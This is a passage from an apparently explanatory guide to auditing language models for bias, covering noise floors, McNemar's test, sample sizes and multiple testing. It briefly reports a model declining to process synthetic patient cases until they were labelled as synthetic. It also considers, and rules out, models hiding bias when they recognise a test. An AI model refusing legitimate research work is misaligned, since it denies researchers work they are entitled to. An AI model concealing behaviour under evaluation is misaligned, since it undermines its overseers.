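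OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from AAVE, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in that dialect. The model may have been responding to informal language, or to an association with race that did not appear in its answers when it was asked about the user's race. The comparison was also uneven, because the "White" version was standard English with no sign of race. The result shows that the model treats AAVE differently, which would affect anyone who writes in it, whatever their race. It is weaker evidence about how the model treats Black users in general, since many of them do not write in AAVE.

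### Unintended changes and sham edits

The 1,000 loan files have this flaw. One version included a sentence about religion and the other did not, so the gap could arise because the model approves slightly more often whenever a file includes a personal detail. In an early version of their medical audit, Bellibatlu and colleagues mentioned language only for patients with limited English. They corrected this by giving every patient a phrase of the same length, either "full English" or "limited English".

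Edits should also keep the text grammatical and plausible. If an auditor changes "he" to "she" but misses one pronoun, the text contradicts itself, and changing a man with prostate cancer into a woman makes the file implausible. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, tests a patient's gender and name separately. One edit changes Keisha from a woman to a man and keeps the name. Another keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, a name from the same group. The first edit creates an unusual patient, so a changed decision might reflect the mismatch between name and gender.

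A sham edit, or placebo, replaces the cue with something irrelevant in the same position to estimate how much of an effect comes from changing the text at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues used three controls: a repeat of the same prompt, a sham attribute (eye colour), and a rare token (an invented nationality). The rare token is useful because some racial terms are rarer than others, and an unusual word might affect a model whatever it means. The researchers would treat a demographic difference as credible only if it exceeded the largest difference produced by the three controls.

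In a pilot with four cases and six decisions each, repeating the identical prompt changed 5 of the 24 decisions, changing eye colour changed 2, and using an invented nationality changed 1. Five demographic edits each changed between 0 and 6. Without the controls, the 6 might have looked like a finding. Two prescribing decisions still seemed suspicious until the researchers noticed that the reference prompt had extra wording at that step, so the patient's description was not the only difference. The model had declined the original request, and the reissued version included a note that the cases were synthetic.

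Sham edits have given mixed results elsewhere:

- In *Compared to What?* (2026), harmless paraphrases of medical cases changed the answer about as often as swapping the patient's gender did.
- In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), irrelevant labels shifted many verdicts when models judged pairs of answers.
- In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026), adding the word "Black" raised an F1 score, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.102 across five models. Adding "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008.

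The last result is hard to explain as a reaction to just any extra word. The paraphrase result is a serious reason for caution about flip rates, but a paraphrase usually changes more words than a gender swap, and equal flip rates can hide a difference in direction. There is no obvious reason for harmless rewording to favour women or men consistently, so the auditor should compare signed gaps as well as flip rates.

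A sham can also show whether a result is specific to the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models to rank identical applications under names from four racial groups, and the models always declared a tie. They also tied every time the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties were therefore not specific to race, as they might have been if the models had recognised a test of bias and hidden a preference.

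Auditors should also check their edits. For the dialect prompts, Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker of AAVE review all 546 translated components, and two needed correction. An automated comparison confirmed that the translations kept every number. A model can do some of this checking. In one automated search for unknown biases, a filter on the edits removed 42% of the candidate cues.

Even an edit to the cue alone can change what a model assumes about details the prompt omits. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a paper on experiments with simulated users, recommends checking outcomes that the edit should not affect. For example, if changing an applicant's religion also changed the model's estimate of their age, a gap in approvals might partly reflect age.

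### Cues that should affect the decision

Some cues are legitimately relevant to the decision. A doctor might reasonably arrange an earlier follow-up for a patient with limited English, so it would not be a fault if the model did the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues list such cases before testing and excuse a difference in one direction only. Earlier follow-up and more referrals for these patients are defensible, but later follow-up and fewer referrals still count against the model.

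They make no such allowance for insurance when the decision concerns pain relief or urgency, because unequal treatment by insurance is a main thing they want to detect. They make none for age either, because emergency staff sometimes underestimate how ill older patients are, and doctors sometimes treat patients too aggressively at the end of life. An exemption in either direction would excuse a known harm. These are the researchers' own judgements on questions clinicians have not settled, and another team could decide differently. Publishing the list beforehand at least stops an auditor from finding a justification after seeing the result.

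## Telling influence from random variation

Even when an edit to the prompt is perfect, the model might have changed its decision without it. In a pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a model exactly the same prompt twice. The prompt described a patient with a raised blood marker of heart damage and an abnormal heart tracing. The model recommended intensive care only once. If one of the prompts had given the patient a different race, the same two answers would have looked like evidence of racial bias.

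### The noise floor

To measure the noise floor for a yes-or-no decision, an auditor runs the same prompt several times, compares every run with every other, and calculates the share of pairs that differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the model admits a patient in nine runs and discharges them in one, nine pairs differ, so the noise floor for that case is 9 in 45, or 20%.

If a model says yes with probability p, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because the answers can be yes then no, or no then yes. The floor is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and highest, at 50%, when yes and no are equally likely.

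Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a model that their software identified as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run the model triaged the patient, ordered tests, reassessed the patient after the results, prescribed treatment and wrote up the case. The researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions along the way. The model disagreed with itself in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 11.7%. The rate varied widely between decisions:

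| Decision | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe an opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% |

A flip rate of 10% would be far above the floor for intensive care but below the floor for admission, so an audit needs a separate floor for each decision. The highest figure may be partly due to a vague question, since the prompt gave no criteria for advising caution. Some of the instability in later decisions also comes from earlier ones. If the model orders different tests in two runs, it gets different results to use when it reassesses the patient.

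The floor also depends on the cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so all the disagreement came from the other 21. An auditor who tests only clear-cut files will find a low floor and learn little about how the model handles borderline ones. A small set of cases also gives an unreliable figure. An earlier run with four cases put the overall floor at 13.6%.

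Checking that a model's overall results stay the same from run to run does not measure the floor. A lender's model could approve 600 of 1,000 files in every run, but a somewhat different 600 each time. Bellibatlu and colleagues mention an earlier medical audit that re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. The models it tested may still have changed their answers on many individual cases.

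### Temperature and voting

Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the measurement on five more models. They tried to reduce the floor either by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, or by running each prompt five times and taking the majority answer. They could not set the temperature for the two Claude models, and they had too few runs of Claude Sonnet 5 to test voting.

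| Model | Default settings | Temperature 0 | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | | 5.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% | 11.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% | 2.7% | 15.2% |

The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, have the lowest and highest floors. Six models are too few to rule out a relationship between size and floor, but an auditor can't assume that a floor measured on one model applies to another.

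Temperature 0 worked well for the four models the researchers ran on their own computer. It worked less well for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they accessed through a commercial provider. That model's floor fell only from 10.0% to 2.4%. A likely reason is that a provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks.

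Voting reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's floor by 39% (confidence interval 18% to 64%). It helps most where the model clearly favors one answer. If yes and no are equally likely, the majority of five answers is as unpredictable as a single answer.

Both methods also change the system under test. At temperature 0 a model gives, roughly speaking, its more likely answer every time. A cue that lowers the probability of approval from 0.51 to 0.49 would then flip the decision in every run, while a cue that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 would never flip it. Voting distorts effects similarly. With a majority of five, a change in probability from 0.5 to 0.6 becomes one from 0.5 to 0.68, but a change from 0.05 to 0.10 shrinks to one from 0.001 to 0.009. An auditor who wants to know how a deployed system treats people should therefore use that system's settings, even if they are noisy.

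### What a flip rate can show

A flip rate close to the floor does not mean that the cue has no effect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues derive an identity that shows why.

Let p₀ be the probability that the model approves a file without the cue, and p₁ the probability that it approves the file with the cue. The auditor runs each version once. The decisions differ if the model approves only the version without the cue or only the version with it, so:

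Expected flip rate = p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = p₀ + p₁ − 2p₀p₁

The floors of the two versions are 2p₀(1 − p₀) and 2p₁(1 − p₁), and their average is p₀ + p₁ − p₀² − p₁². Subtracting this average from the expected flip rate leaves p₀² + p₁² − 2p₀p₁, which is (p₁ − p₀)². Therefore:

**Expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p₁ − p₀)²**

Suppose a sentence about religion lowers the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.5. The floor is 0.48 without the sentence and 0.50 with it, for an average of 0.49. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. The 10-point drop in approval is a large effect, but it raises the flip rate only one percentage point above the average floor. An audit of a few hundred files would probably not detect that difference, so a flip rate near the floor is not evidence of fairness.

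The identity uses the average of both floors, and many auditors would measure only the floor of the original prompt. That comparison can mislead in either direction. Each row below has a 10-point effect:

| p₀ | p₁ | Floor without cue | Floor with cue | Average floor | Expected flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 48% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 48% | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 0% | 18% | 9% | 10% |

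In the middle row, the cue makes the model's decisions more consistent, and the flip rate is below the original prompt's floor. In the bottom row, the model always refuses the original file, so the flip rate exceeds that prompt's floor by the full 10 points. A flip rate is therefore much more informative for files on which the model is normally certain than for borderline ones. If the auditor reruns both versions and finds clearly different floors, that also suggests the cue has changed the probabilities.

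Over many files, the flip rate exceeds the average floor by the average of the squared effects, while the signed gap is the average effect. A cue could produce a 3-point gap by raising every file's probability of approval by 3 points, which would add less than a tenth of a point to the flip rate. It could also produce that gap by turning 3 in every 100 files from certain refusals into certain approvals, which would add 3 points to the flip rate. With enough data, comparing the two measures would show whether an effect is spread thinly across many files or concentrated in a few.

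The identity also assumes that the two runs are independent. Some interfaces accept a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, and two prompts that share a seed can disagree less often than the floor. Young and Matthews found this in their pain audit, which reports a floor beside its flip rates.

### McNemar's test

In the example of the 1,000 loan files, the flip rate was 6% and the floor 5%. If the cue had no effect, a flip rate based on 1,000 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The observed rate is only about 1.4 standard errors above the floor, and chance alone would produce a rate at least that high in roughly one audit in 12. The evidence is weaker still because this calculation treats the floor as known exactly, and in practice the auditor has to estimate it.

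The direction of the flips is much stronger evidence, because the 60 discordant pairs split 45 to 15. McNemar's test (1947) measures how surprising that split would be if each discordant pair were a fair coin toss. On average, 60 tosses give 30 heads, with a standard deviation of √60 / 2, or about 3.9. A count of 45 is 15 above the average, or about 3.9 standard deviations.

In general, if b discordant pairs go one way and c go the other, the test statistic is:

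z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Its square, (b − c)² / (b + c), follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom when the cue has no effect and there are enough discordant pairs. For the loan files it is 30² / 60 = 15. A common variant, the continuity correction, subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which gives 29² / 60, or about 14, and a p-value of about 0.0002.

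The test does not need an estimate of the floor. If the cue has no effect on a file, the model approves each version with the same probability p. It then approves only the version with the cue with probability p(1 − p), and only the version without the cue with the same probability. The discordant pairs should therefore split evenly however noisy the model is, so one run of each version is enough. The floor still matters for planning, because a noisier model requires a larger sample.

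The test has several versions. The exact version adds up the coin-toss probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the one observed. The mid-p version does the same but counts the observed split's probability at half weight. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) illustrates the differences with a study of 161 cancer patients before and after a treatment. Sixteen patients had a complete response only after the treatment, and six only before it.

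| Version | p-value, split of 45 to 15 | p-value, split of 16 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00011 | 0.033 |
| With continuity correction | 0.00018 | 0.055 |
| Exact | 0.00013 | 0.053 |
| Mid-p | 0.00009 | 0.035 |

The choice of version makes no practical difference for the loan files, but it determines whether the result for the cancer patients passes the usual 5% threshold. Fagerland and colleagues calculated each version's false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, the exact test produced false positives only 2% of the time on average, so it is too cautious and will miss real effects. The plain test's rate never exceeded 5.4%, and the mid-p test's never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend either of these two over the exact and corrected versions. An auditor should pick one before seeing the data.

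The order of the runs matters too. If an auditor runs all the files without the cue on Monday and all the files with it on Friday, and the provider updates the model on Wednesday, any effect of the update will look like an effect of the cue. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the files with and without the cue in random order and recording the time of each run.

### Effects that cancel

McNemar's test detects a cue that pushes decisions mostly in one direction. If the cue helps some applicants and hurts as many others, the discordant pairs will split about evenly and the test will miss the effect. An applicant's sex had this kind of effect in Kline and colleagues' study of employers.

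Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated this problem, using the answer rates they had observed for Claude Haiku 4.5. In one scenario the cue had no effect. In another it raised the probability of a yes by 10 points in every case, and in the last it raised the probability by 10 points in half the cases and lowered it by 10 points in the rest. They ran 2,000 simulated audits for each scenario and number of cases, with one run of each version per case. The exact McNemar test gave a significant result in these shares of the audits:

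| Cases | No effect | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

With 300 cases, the test nearly always detected the effects that ran in one direction but almost never detected the opposing effects, although they were just as large for each individual. The flip rate rose with both, from an average of 7.8% with no effect to 12.2% with effects in the same direction and 11.7% with opposing effects. Most of the simulated cases started with a nearly certain yes or no, as in the bottom row of the table of 10-point effects, so the shifts produced many new flips. With more borderline cases, the rise would have been smaller.

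An auditor who suspects opposing effects can divide the files into groups in advance and test each group separately. A sentence about religion might help applicants with strong finances and hurt those with weak ones. This works only if the auditor guesses which groups separate the opposing effects.

The alternative is to run both versions of each file many times. The auditor can then calculate how often a run with the cue disagrees with a run without it, and subtract the average disagreement between runs of the same version. By the identity, the result estimates the average squared effect. Squares are never negative, so effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

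Any claim about a particular file also requires repeated runs. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, ten runs of each version estimate the 10-point difference with a standard error of 22 points, which is too large to be useful. A hundred runs of each reduce the standard error to 7 points, and about 400 reduce it to 3.5. Auditors can rarely afford this for more than a few files. A newspaper needs these runs to show that a model treated one named applicant differently because of religion. A regulator asking whether the model tends to favour religious applicants can instead run each version once and spend the money on more files.

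Running the same files more times is no substitute for testing more files. An auditor who runs both versions of 16 files 100 times each has 1,600 pairs, and may have convincing evidence that the cue affects those 16 files. But the result is weak evidence about other applicants, for the same reason that a million prompts about Greg and Jamal are weak evidence about other names.

### Comparing free text

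Many systems give advice or write letters instead of making yes-or-no decisions. Two pieces of free text almost always differ in wording, so counting flips is no use. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method called distribution-based perturbation analysis, which compares many answers to one version of a prompt with many answers to another. It has four steps:

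1. Run the original prompt and the changed prompt the same number of times, say ten each.
2. Measure how similar the answers are in meaning. A separate model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Ten original answers make 45 pairs with one another, which show how much the answers vary anyway. They make 100 pairs with the ten answers to the changed prompt.
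3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarity scores are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. The result is the effect size.
4. Find out how large the effect size would be by chance. Pool the 20 answers, divide them at random into two groups of ten, and repeat the calculation. Do this many times and count how often the random division gives an effect at least as large as the real one.

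If 12 of 999 random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real division does, the p-value is (12 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.013. If the change to the prompt made no difference, it would not matter which answers came from which prompt, so the real division should look like any random one. McNemar's test uses similar logic. Shuffling needs no further calls to the model. The test has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

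Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a healthcare question, adding instructions such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to change the answers little and four other roles to change them more. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while two of the other roles did for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, three medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, although Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B matched their expectations, with effects from three of the other roles and none of the medical ones.

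These results depend heavily on how the auditor measures similarity. For GPT-3.5, the medical roles had no significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model, but all eight roles had one with each of three other embedding models. The distance measure also matters. In another comparison, two of the eight roles had significant effects under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and all eight did under energy distance. The child and comedian roles usually had the largest effects, so the ranking of roles varies less than which effects are significant. An auditor who chose the embedding model and distance measure after seeing the results could make many findings appear or disappear.

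Telling a model to act as a doctor may well change its wording slightly, and the more sensitive measures may well have detected this. With enough runs, nearly any change to a prompt will produce a statistically significant result, so the size of the effect matters more than the p-value. But the size is hard to interpret on its own. For GPT-4, "Act as a doctor" had an effect of 0.22 that was indistinguishable from chance, while "Act as a comedian" had an effect of 0.32 with a p-value below 0.001.

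Longer prompts made the roles' effects harder to detect. Five of the eight roles had a significant effect in 200-token prompts, but none did in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens. The effect of a single sentence about an applicant's religion could be similarly hard to detect in a long loan file.

The method also does not show which answers were better for the person concerned, and each test covers only one prompt. It can also miss a difference in the decision itself. An embedding model might rate a letter approving a loan as close in meaning to one refusing it, because both may discuss the same income and debts in similar words. If the text contains a decision, it is safer to extract the decision and apply McNemar's test to it, and to compare texts only for differences in tone or advice that a yes-or-no answer would not capture.

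## Sample size, power and false positives

An audit can miss a real effect or report one that does not exist. Power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of reporting an effect when there is none. After an auditor chooses both and the smallest effect worth finding, a formula gives the number of prompt pairs to run.

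### How many pairs an audit needs

Each loan file gets a score of +1 if the model approves only the version with the sentence about religion, −1 if it approves only the version without it, and 0 if the two decisions agree. The average score is the signed gap, g. The scores have a variance of D − g², where D is the discordant share (the flip rate as a proportion). The standard error of the estimated gap over N files is therefore √((D − g²) / N), or √(D / N) if the true gap is zero.

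The estimate is significant when it exceeds z_a√(D / N), where z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must lie above it by z_b standard errors, where z_b is 0.84. Setting g equal to the sum of these two distances and solving for N gives:

N = (z_a√D + z_b√(D − g²))² / g²

Connor published this formula in 1987, and statistics packages such as Stata include it (the command is *power pairedproportions*). According to SAS, it slightly overestimates the number of pairs needed. An auditor who plans to use the exact version of McNemar's test should add some pairs anyway, because Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact version has considerably less power than the plain and mid-p versions.

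At the 5% level and 80% power, the formula gives these approximate numbers of pairs:

| Discordant share | To detect a 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1,960 | 490 | 75 |
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,175 | 185 |
| 8.7% | 6,800 | 1,700 | 270 |
| 23.7% | 18,600 | 4,650 | 740 |
| 30% | 23,500 | 5,900 | 940 |

For small gaps, the number of pairs needed is about N = 8D / g², where D is the share of pairs that are discordant and g is the gap. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of pairs needed, while doubling the discordant share doubles that number.

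A paired audit needs far fewer queries when the model is consistent. If the auditor sent each file in only one version, and the model approved about half of them, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 9,800 files in each group, or 19,600 queries. The paired audit with a discordant share of 6% takes 2,350 queries. The saving shrinks as the model becomes noisier. If the model's decisions were random, with a 50% chance of approval for every file, the discordant share would be 50% and the paired audit would need about 9,800 pairs, the same number of queries as the unpaired audit.

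A small effect spread over many files adds little to the flip rate, so most of the discordant share is the noise floor, and the noise floor determines how many pairs the audit needs. The table's 2.5%, 8.7% and 23.7% are the floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for Qwen3 4B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-3 Mini. Detecting the same 2-point gap takes more than nine times as many pairs with Phi-3 Mini as with Qwen3 4B. The number also varies between decisions by the same model. An audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 would need about 430 pairs for the decision to move a patient to intensive care and about 2,800 for the decision to admit.

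The auditor has to guess the discordant share before the audit, and a small pilot estimates it poorly. Bellibatlu and colleagues used an illustrative target of 25 discordant pairs. To expect that many, they would have needed 184 cases based on the floor they estimated from four cases, but 289 based on the floor from sixteen. Even 289 cases would give 80% power only for a gap of about 5 points.

*Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026), written for clinical trials, re-estimates the share of discordant pairs during the study and leaves the target effect unchanged. An auditor could correct an initial guess of that share in the same way, by counting the discordant pairs so far without looking at which way they split. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way whatever the total, so knowing the total does not make a false positive more likely.

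### The smallest effect a study can find

When the number of files is fixed, the auditor can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the study would detect with the chosen power. This is roughly 2.8√(D / N), or 2.2 points for the 1,000 loan files with a discordant share of 6%. Smaller gaps can still reach significance, and a gap of 1.5 points would do so about half the time.

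Two comparisons on the same set of cases can have very different minimum detectable effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares methods that help models answer questions about long videos. One kind of change to the system altered few answers (discordant shares between 2.5% and 7.5%), and another altered many more. With the same number of questions, a 3.0-point gain from the first kind was therefore better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from the second.

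Small audits can detect only large effects. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) planned *Qistas* to test how models treat different Iraqi communities, and they calculated its detectable effects before running any model. One test uses 50 pairs of requests to see whether a model refuses to answer about one group more often than another. If 30% of the pairs are discordant, meaning the model refuses one request but not the other, the test has 15 such pairs and can reliably detect a difference only if about 84% or more of them favor the same group. That is a gap in refusal rates of about 20 percentage points.

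Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied the same calculation to public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of questions. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. The resolution ratio, q, is the actual number of questions divided by this required number, and a comparison with q below 1 is unresolved. For the loan files, a 3-point gap needs about 520 pairs, so 1,000 pairs give a q of 1.9.

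On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less. On another, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were unresolved. In a third case, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by the plain McNemar test and 0.054 by the exact test. For that comparison, q was about one half.

For a single comparison, q contains no information beyond the test statistic, as Kotawala acknowledges. It equals (z / 2.8)², so a result that just reaches p = 0.05 has a q of about 0.49. This value is useful as a warning, because if the true gap were exactly the one observed, a second study of the same size would reach significance only half the time. A low q does not show that two models are equally good.

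Kotawala also describes a shortcut that understates the required number of questions by half. Suppose one model answers 65% of questions correctly, another answers 60%, and their answers have a correlation of 0.3. The shortcut takes 736 from a formula for unpaired data and multiplies it by 1 − 0.3 to account for the pairing, which gives 515. The correct number is 1,028, because the difference between the models includes the variance of both models' answers and 736 accounts for only one. An auditor can test a calculator by entering these two rates for an unpaired comparison, which should give about 1,470 questions per group.

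### Why prompts are not independent

All these numbers apply only if every pair provides independent evidence. Audits rarely meet that condition, because auditors generate many prompts from a few templates, cases and names.

Suppose the 1,000 loan files came from 20 basic applications, each in 50 variants with different addresses and amounts. If the sentence about religion helps self-employed applicants and nobody else, all the variants of a self-employed application will tend to shift together. The usual correction divides the number of pairs by the design effect:

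Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their differences. With 50 variants per application and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The p-value for the split of 45 to 15 would then rise from about 0.0001 to about 0.11. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about prompts built from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

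The effect on real tests can be just as large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test gave only about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would. On another reading test, the same correction raised the standard error by only 10%.

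Pairing removes some of this clustering. If a template describes an excellent applicant, the model will approve nearly all its variants with or without the cue, and this shared tendency cancels out of the differences. The cue's effect still tends to vary from one template to another, and large clusters magnify even slight variation. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 leaderboard questions into 14 subjects, with about 860 in each. For two neighbouring models, a correlation of only 0.036 raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mainly from a few subjects. After this correction, six of the nine gaps were unresolved, up from four.

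Names form clusters too, as with Greg and Jamal, but an audit with many names can still have few independent profiles. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests built from only 12 basic profiles in each of three fields. They left out each profile in turn to check that no single one was responsible for their main results.

As with names, the simplest remedy is to average the results within each independent unit and test the averages. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) has about 2 billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant, so it averages the scores for each entity. The sample size is then the number of entities, not the number of model responses. Where units differ in size, the auditor can resample whole templates with replacement and see how much the result varies.

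### More cases or more reruns

Rerunning the same prompts takes less work than writing new ones, but it reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller separates the variance of a comparison into random variation between runs of the same question and real variation between questions. The random variation falls in proportion to the number of reruns, but rerunning does not reduce the variation between questions.

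In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions. The minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, more runs could not reduce it below 6.6 points. Running about 610 questions once each would also achieve 7.5 points, with less than a third of the queries needed to run 198 questions ten times.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually exceeded the variation between questions. On a programming test with 164 problems, averaging over reruns reduced the smallest significant difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. An audit would show a similar pattern if a cue shifted the results for every file by the same small amount, and reruns would then help almost as much as new files.

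For a given number of queries, new files reduce both the variance between files and the variance between runs of the same file, whereas reruns reduce only the second. Reruns make sense when suitable files are scarce, or when the auditor wants to know about particular files. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing computer code, ran each task 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, and at the upper end 13 runs of a task gave barely more information than one.

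If the interface returns token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, the auditor can remove the sampling noise by comparing the probability of "approve" in the two versions of the prompt. In one of Miller's examples, this cuts the variance of a score by two-thirds. Lowering the temperature is not equivalent, because it can turn random variation into differences between questions that reruns cannot remove.

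### Testing many cues

Suppose an auditor tests 50 cues at the 5% significance level, and none of them affects the model. The auditor should expect 2.5 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An auditor who reports only the most striking cue will therefore usually have a statistically significant result to report, even though no cue has an effect.

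The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, a result must have a p-value below 0.001, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. This stricter threshold raises the sample needed to detect a 2-point gap with a discordant share of 6% from 1,175 pairs per cue to about 2,560. For the 40 comparisons on Kotawala's first leaderboard, the correction multiplied the required number of questions by 2.11.

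When the sample size is fixed, correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) audited models that imitate survey respondents, using 100 pairs for each comparison. The minimum detectable effect was 0.28 standard deviations without correction. In the test of altered personal details, it rose to 0.50 with Holm's method, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. Changing the imaginary respondent's education had an effect of 0.59, which was large enough to detect after correction, but changing the gender had an effect of 0.12, which was far too small to detect even without it.

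Controlling the false discovery rate, as Kline and colleagues did for their list of 23 employers, is less demanding because it allows a small share of false findings. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each rank its own limit. With 50 tests and a target rate of 5%, the limits are 0.001 for the smallest p-value, 0.002 for the next, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

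In this invented example, the other 45 p-values are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The auditor would report five cues without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Bonferroni. The right choice depends on how the results will be used. A developer who wants a list of cues to investigate can accept a few false entries. A newspaper that intends to accuse a lender over one cue out of 50 should use Bonferroni, the stricter method, because it can't risk a false positive.

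Neither correction helps if the test has the wrong null hypothesis. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 330 tests, covering 30 areas of use and 11 models. Each tested whether the flip rate was above 5%, an allowance for errors in reading the model's answers. But five of the six models that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured had noise floors above 5% at their default settings. With enough cases, the test would flag such a model even if names had no effect on it. *When Names Change Verdicts* also compares name swaps with random word changes, which is a more useful safeguard.

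A statistical correction does not protect against mistakes in the design. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, applications with one group of names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval far from zero. They then noticed that their schedule had given that group weaker applications. Among applications that both groups shared, the difference was 0.01.

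### Looking early and choosing afterwards

Testing a single cue repeatedly as results come in also raises the false positive rate. If an auditor checks the result after every 200 files, up to five times, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, a cue with no effect will produce a false positive about 14% of the time.

The easiest solution is to fix the number of files in advance and test once. An auditor who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold that remains valid however often they check the results. Automated searches for cues need some rule of this kind. Kotawala found that such a threshold would require a sample about 2.15 times as large on the leaderboard with 12,032 questions. One gap with a p-value of 0.00006 in an ordinary test did not meet the stricter threshold.

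Adding data after seeing a disappointing result is another form of looking early. Vohra and Ravikiran enlarged one part of their audit after seeing its first estimate, but they disclosed this and kept the extra data out of their planned tests.

Choices made after the data arrive are harder to correct for, because nobody counts the analyses that the auditor considered and dropped. An auditor could test approvals or interest rates, analyze the models together or separately, and leave out files with odd answers. Each choice may be reasonable, but picking the version with the smallest p-value amounts to running multiple tests without correcting for them. Bellibatlu and colleagues thought at first, based on six runs per case, that their six models fell into groups whose members were unstable on similar decisions. They withdrew the claim when the pattern disappeared after they extended five of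 the models to ten runs.

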